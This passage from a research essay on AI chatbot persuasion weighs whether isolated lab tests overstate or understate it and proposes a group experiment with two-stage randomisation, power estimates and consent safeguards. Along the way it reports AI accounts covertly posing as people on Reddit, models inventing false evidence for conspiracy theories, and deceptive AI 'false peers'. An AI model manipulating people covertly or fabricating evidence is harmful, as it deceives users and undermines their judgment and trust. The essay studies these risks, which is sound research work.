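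How often people raise a subject therefore matters a lot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. These findings can both be true because a tiny share of an enormous number of conversations is still a large number. The argument that isolated tests overstate AI persuasion is convincing for campaigns that approach strangers, but less convincing for a company that slants its answers to questions people already ask, such as what to do with a pension.

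### The case that tests understate it

Laboratory tests may understate how persuasive models can be. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two results for GPT-4o. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments the model wrote in the style of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the Zurich team's secret experiment on the forum itself, the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile. Linch thinks practical and ethical limits constrain most laboratory tests, while real manipulators can lie about who they are, as the Zurich accounts did.

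The two percentiles measure different things. Contractors judged how good an argument was, while Reddit users reported whether it had changed their minds. Posting only the best of sixteen drafts, as the Zurich team did, is the kind of extra effort Linch has in mind, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap it explains. Some tests already allow lying. Costello and colleagues allowed their models to invent evidence, and 82% of the checked claims that Grok 4 made in favour of conspiracy theories were false.

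The idea that a determined developer could make a chatbot more persuasive has better support. Post-training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 50% in the AISI study. Velez and colleagues did no post-training and changed only the chatbot's instructions, which they deliberately kept mild.

Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because he gives more weight to how little effect AI seems to have had so far. His estimate is reasonable for 2026, but it mixes ability with opportunity. AI may be very good at persuading people and still have had little effect because it has had few chances to do so.

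Repeated contact might also make a chatbot more persuasive than a single test suggests. The field experiment offers little support for this, since weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew. But its participants did not have long, open arguments about basic income every week. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 770 Italian adults had conversations of this kind, discussing the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. Researchers can use the dataset to study how opinions develop, though regular users have many more than four conversations.

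The evidence on trust is mixed. In the field experiment, participants' trust in the platform rose a little during the first four weeks, and the covert effect was larger among those who trusted it (0.060 compared with 0.021), but that difference could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. If using a chatbot every day builds trust but also makes people familiar with its patterns, the two effects may partly cancel out.

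Retelling could also add to the effect. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which everyone read the same argument against their own view, but some believed a person had written it and others believed AI had. Those who believed AI had written it were more open to the argument, and in one experiment they were also more willing to share information and look for more. This is some reason to expect spillover from AI messages, though the sharing result is based on what people said they would do.

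A persuader can reach people through chatbots it doesn't control. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video appeared that accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. A voter who heard the rumour from a neighbour and checked it with a chatbot could have taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation, though both came from the same video. The article doesn't establish how many voters this happened to, or whether it affected anyone's vote.

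### Which way the test errs

Critics who say that tests overstate AI's power mostly point to how seldom people give a persuader their attention, while those who say that tests understate it mostly point to what a persuader could do with that attention and what happens to the message afterwards. They can both be right about the same chatbot. Strangers give political texts so little attention that no plausible amount of retelling would make up for it. Much more depends on what users say to one another when a large part of the population already consults a chatbot, but there is no direct evidence on this.

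In the table, "too high" means that an isolated-subject test probably gives a larger figure than the persuader would achieve in ordinary life.

| What the isolated test leaves out | Its estimate is probably | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can ignore the persuader or never raise the subject | Too high | Strong: a large field experiment and low reply rates to campaign texts |
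| Weeks or months pass before people act | Too high | Strong: effects shrank in several experiments |
| Somebody warns the target what the persuader wants | Too high | Moderate for a researcher's warning, none for a friend's |
| Other people raise objections or know the facts | Too high, especially for false claims | Moderate for small groups, none with a chatbot as the persuader |
| Other people heard the same message and repeat it | Too low, if listeners count the repetition as new evidence | Moderate in laboratory tasks, but discussion did not strengthen the articles about campaign money |
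| People know that everyone else heard the message | Too low, mainly for public actions | Limited: a few field experiments with radio |
| Targets pass the message to people the persuader missed | Too low for the total effect | Strong for voting, weak for opinions, and only imaginary posts for chatbots |
| False peers join the conversation | Too low, if the peers agree with the persuader | Weak: in the experiment by Sasaki and Inaba, a peer that gave in was not clearly better than no peer |
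| The persuader is free to deceive or trained to persuade | Too low | Moderate: training raised the effect, while the benefit of lying is less clear |
| Contact is repeated and trust grows | Unclear | Weak: no growth over eight weeks of brief remarks, and little on longer arguments |

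## How could a test let its subjects talk?

Song and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when someone leaves an opinionated chatbot and talks to another person, but the other person was an assistant with a script. Letting real targets compare notes takes a different design. Vaccine researchers already have one, because a vaccine can protect people who never received it if their vaccinated neighbours stop infecting them. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, traces the problem to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 singled out events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected, a class that includes both infections and rumours.

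### Drawing lots twice

In an isolated-subject test, researchers draw lots once, to decide who meets the persuader. In the design that the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran analysed in 2008, they draw twice. They first draw a saturation for each group and then draw which of its members to treat, as Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, describe. A persuasion test would also draw whether each group may talk. With groups of four, it could run like this:

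1. Participants rate a statement privately, and the researchers sort them into groups at random.
2. The researchers draw each group's saturation (none, one, two or all four members) and whether it will talk.
3. They draw which members meet the persuader. The others chat with the same model about something unrelated.
4. Talking groups discuss the statement for ten minutes. In silent groups, each member spends the ten minutes writing down their thoughts alone.
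5. Everybody rates the statement again, privately.

The test needs control groups whose members talk to each other but have never talked to the chatbot. Discussion can shift opinions by itself, and without these groups the researchers would attribute that shift to the chatbot.

The two draws have worked outside the laboratory. In *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, researchers assigned each village a dosage and then chose households within it. Baird and colleagues list another example, Sinclair and colleagues' American experiment with letters to voters.

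### Three effects

Let Y(z, p) be the average change of view in talking groups at saturation p, where z is 1 for members who met the persuader and 0 for members who didn't. Then

direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)

spillover effect = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)

total effect = p × [Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0)] + (1 − p) × [Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)]

As in Dana's office, the direct effect compares reached and unreached members of the same group, and the spillover effect compares unreached members with people in groups where nobody met the persuader. The total effect is now an average per member, so multiplying it by the number of members gives the kind of total that Dana cared about. (Halloran calls this average the "overall" effect and uses "total" for the effect on treated people only, which is worth knowing before reading the literature.)

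The direct effect can be very misleading on its own. Baird and colleagues give the example of deworming, where treated people soon catch worms again from untreated neighbours. Treated and untreated people in the same village end up about equally healthy, so the direct effect is close to zero at every saturation, even though treating everybody would work. Likewise, if four people always talk until they agree, a researcher who compared them with one another would conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

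The total effect also has no single value for a given chatbot, because it depends on how the researchers assigned the treatment. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) calls this "somewhat awkward". A developer's claim that "this model moves people by 10 points" is therefore incomplete unless it states what share of the group used the model and whether group members talked to each other.

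### A hypothetical result

Suppose the experiment produces the numbers below. They are invented, and they assume that talk without the persuader changes nothing.

| Group | Members who met the persuader | Members who didn't | Group average | Forecast from the isolated test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent, half reached | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Talking, half reached | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Silent, all reached | 10 | none | 10 | 10 |
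| Talking, all reached | 12 | none | 12 | 10 |

The isolated effect is 10 points, so the forecast is 10 multiplied by the saturation. In the half-reached groups that talk, the direct effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points, the spillover effect is 3 points, and the total effect is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 points, so the forecast of 5 is too high. When the persuader reaches everybody, the forecast of 10 is 2 points too low.

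Both results could come from ordinary conversation. In a half-reached group, two members have heard only their own side of the question and push back. Their objections reduce the total persuasion by more than their own small shift adds to it. In a fully reached group, nobody pushes back, and each member hears the chatbot's case from three other people.

No fixed correction would make the isolated test's forecast accurate at every saturation here. Multiplying the forecast by 0.9 would make it correct at half saturation but increase the error at full saturation. At some saturation in between, the uncorrected forecast would probably be right by accident.

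### What it costs

People who have just talked to one another tend to give similar answers, so a fourth member of a group adds less information than a fourth stranger would. Statisticians measure the similarity with the within-group correlation ρ, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. When researchers treat either everyone in a group or no one, and groups have n members, the sample has to grow by a factor of

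1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With groups of four and a within-group correlation of 0.2, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. A study that needs 1,000 isolated people would need 1,600 people in 400 groups. Groups of ten would raise the factor to 2.8.

The test needs even more people if the persuader reaches only half the members of each treated group, because only that half have met the persuader. Measuring the effect on them with the same precision would take about 2,000 people by Baird and colleagues' formula, split equally between these groups and groups the persuader doesn't reach.

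The question itself increases the required sample even more. Suppose changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. A test that keeps people isolated then needs only about 125 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. To detect the 2 points that talk adds when everyone is reached, researchers have to compare talking and silent groups, with and without the persuader, and they need about 16,000 people. Detecting the half-point loss at half saturation would take roughly 260,000, more than three times as many as took part in the AISI study. A first experiment should therefore compare full saturation with none and look only for large effects of talk.

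To measure how the effects change with saturation, researchers should choose two levels that are far apart. For groups of four with this correlation, Baird and colleagues' formula gives about 14% and 86% as the best pair. The closest possible levels in such groups are 25% and 75%, which means treating one member or three.

Drawing lots also keeps the averages unbiased when some members influence a group more than others do. But *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) notes that researchers can't calculate the margin of error properly without a further assumption. A common one is that only the number of treated members matters, not who they are. That is doubtful when one member has much more influence than the rest, such as a manager in an office.

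### What to vary

Once the basic experiment works, changing one thing at a time could show why talk helps or hurts the persuader.

The chatbot could give all four members the same case, or make them promises that can't all be true, as Dana did with Priya and Tom. If the conflicting promises worked well in groups that couldn't talk and badly in groups that could, members would be catching the contradiction. If they worked equally well in both, the transcripts would show whether members hadn't mentioned the promises to each other or had mentioned them and didn't mind the conflict.

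Strangers are easy to recruit, but they have little reason to trust each other and will never meet again. Groups of friends would show whether trust makes people more willing to correct one another or more willing to go along. Friends are also more alike than strangers, and a correlation of 0.4 would raise the sample factor to 2.2. They also have friends outside the group, which makes it harder to tell how much of their social circle the test has reached. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered its programme to 80% of them, so the true saturation was 20%. Similarly, four friends who have all met the chatbot look like a fully reached group, but if each has twenty close contacts, only three of those contacts have met it.

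To test false peers, the researchers could give one seat to an AI that poses as a participant and comes to agree with the persuader. They would also need groups with a neutral AI in that seat and groups with the seat empty, because a peer who changes sides can make persuasion more effective than a stubborn peer does, as Sasaki and Inaba found, without clearly making it more effective than it would be with no peer.

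A test could let some groups consult a second AI during their discussion. Half of these groups would get another company's model, and the rest would get a fresh copy of the persuader with the same instructions. If agreement from the copy made people just as confident as agreement from the other model, they would be counting one source twice.

The researchers could also tell one member what the chatbot was for and see whether the warning reached the other three. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who got such a warning wrote slightly more messages than people who hadn't (3.4 against 3.0), even though they rated the chatbot as more manipulative. It is unknown whether they would have passed that judgement on to anyone.

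The timing of the discussion matters for decisions about money. Participants could stake their bonus on an investment before the discussion in some groups and after it in others. The difference would show how much money a conversation saves people who haven't paid yet. It might also show that people who have already paid defend their choice and so recruit the others.

Finally, a survey a month later would show whether the effect of talk lasts. In their follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't separate forgetting from the influence of friends. Silent groups would help a little, but their members also talk to people once they go home. They wouldn't talk to others who had used the same chatbot, though, unless the researchers left a group chat open.

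These seven choices alone allow 128 combinations, so nobody will test them all. Conflicting messages look like the best place to start. Personalisation added so little persuasion in the AISI study that tailoring could reduce persuasion overall if tailored messages become less convincing once subjects talk to each other.

### Keeping four people in a chat

*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free platform, built largely at Google DeepMind, that lets researchers set up private chats with a language model, live group chats and surveys without writing code. It can hold people in a lobby and then move them into groups. Older tools such as Empirica and oTree also handle live groups, but they require considerable programming skill and weren't designed for AI participants. In twelve months of public access, 88 experimenters ran studies on Deliberate Lab with 9,195 participants.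 Akbulut and colleagues used it for their one-to-one manipulation studies and could have used its group chats to let participants talk to each other.

Dropout is the main practical problem, since one person leaving can spoil a whole group's data. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving, about a third of groups of four will lose somebody. Deliberate Lab lets researchers check who is still active and replace people during a session. Replacements would be risky in this experiment, because someone who arrives after the private chats hasn't met the persuader and lowers the saturation. It would be safer to fill every group before the chats and analyse it at the saturation it was randomly assigned, even if somebody leaves.

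An extra rating between the private chat and the discussion would measure the isolated effect for the same people. But Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, warn that repeated questions may encourage people to stick to their answers. Asking only half the groups for this rating would show whether the question itself made a difference.

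Reading the transcripts can't settle which arguments changed people's minds. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2018) explain why in *Measuring and Modeling Persuasion within Small Groups*. They studied town hall meetings on the US budget, held in 19 cities on one day in 2010, where organisers shuffled table cards to seat nearly 3,000 people at random, typically ten to a table. This randomised who sat together but not what they said. If groups that mention the broken heating turn against the move, the heating may have put them off, or people who already disliked the move may have brought it up. To find out, researchers would have to choose some groups at random and tell one member of each about the heating.

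### Could language models stand in for the targets?

Testing sixteen thousand people is expensive, but simulating them costs very little, and most researchers think simulated people can't be harmed. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of the persuasive techniques in everyday chatbot conversations, simulated both the chatbot and the user to avoid putting real users at risk.

The most relevant simulation comes from an August 2026 preprint, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Salesforce placed AI agents in five networks of 18 to 42 members, copied from Twitter. Either one agent argued for a policy statement or two argued on opposite sides, while the ordinary agents read posts, replied and passed them on for ten rounds. The researchers measured every ordinary agent's view after each round. They ran the simulation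 4,400 times, using four models and 55 statements.

When two persuaders competed, agents moved towards the one they had seen more of. Over a whole run, the persuaders' own posts were associated with shifts of 16 to 32% of the scale. Ordinary agents' posts relaying the case against the statement were associated with a further 1.5 to 5%, so messages did spread second-hand, though weakly. With a lone persuader, most agents in the four sparser networks moved that persuader's way, but only 22 to 52% did in the densest one. Agents with more contacts might keep each other from moving, but one dense network is weak evidence for that.

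Other results make it hard to treat these agents as stand-ins for people. With one persuader, the number of persuasive posts an agent had seen barely predicted how far it moved next. With two, the agents' views settled close to the answer the underlying model gives when asked about the statement without context, so the simulation may partly have measured the models' own opinions. The preprint also acknowledges that its results haven't been checked against human data. Its agents could always see one another's posts, so it has no silent groups for comparison.

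Direct comparisons of models with people are discouraging. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies from r/changemyview. One reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. The models, playing the poster, were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some models were persuaded too easily and others not easily enough. People were more persuaded by replies that added something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. This is a serious flaw if models are to stand in for people comparing notes, because much of what a friend offers is new information.

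*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results. The researchers asked 391 British people for their views before and after reading three Reddit comments, and had six models imitate each person. When given each person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no clear overall lean. But their individual answers were off by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and they changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Without the real starting views, all six failed. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round begins from the slightly wrong views produced by the last. A simulated discussion is especially exposed to this because it needs many rounds.

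Moore and colleagues report the result most relevant to groups. They tested a deliberately stupid persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the statement. Ordinary simulated targets shifted their views more in response to this persuader than to GPT-5's real arguments. One went from 3% to 92% agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet, while the persuader was arguing the opposite. Among six persuaders, the repeater ranked first or second with ordinary simulated targets, but last with a target that tracked its beliefs in an explicit probability model. That second kind of target also seemed about as human as real participants, though the judge was another language model.

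If repetition alone sways simulated targets, a group chat among four of them will probably exaggerate how much people persuade each other by repeating a chatbot's claim. Simulations are still useful for testing the software and finding confusing instructions before any real person sees them, but developers can't yet use them to learn whether talk weakens or strengthens a model's influence. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) similarly suggests that MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to get money out of another, may overstate how easily people would pay.

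### People who never agreed to take part

When subjects are isolated, researchers know exactly whom they have exposed to manipulation and can undo some of the effects. Akbulut and colleagues ended their study with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. If participants talk to other people before then, the claims reach people who never saw a consent form and won't see the quiz. A participant may also repeat a claim at home and leave out the correction.

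Closed groups of strangers mostly avoid this. All four members consent, including those who never talk to the chatbot, and the discussion and debriefing take place in one sitting. The researchers can then show the whole group what the chatbot told each member, which is probably a better debriefing than any of them would get alone.

A consent form with the line "some of you may receive misleading information" works much like a warning, and warnings make chatbots less persuasive. If every group reads the same form, the comparison between talking and silent groups is still fair, but both will show smaller effects than an unsuspecting public would. The form might also prompt people to compare notes more carefully than they normally would.

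Experiments with real families or offices are harder to defend. Researchers most want to measure the people the persuader never reached, and surveying them without telling them why would repeat part of what the Zurich team did on Reddit. The researchers could enrol the whole household and use only accurate arguments on a subject where changing someone's mind does no harm. That would show how far an honest message spreads and how much families argue back, but not what happens to a lie. Experiments with lies probably have to stay in closed groups, where the researchers can reach everyone who heard the lie.
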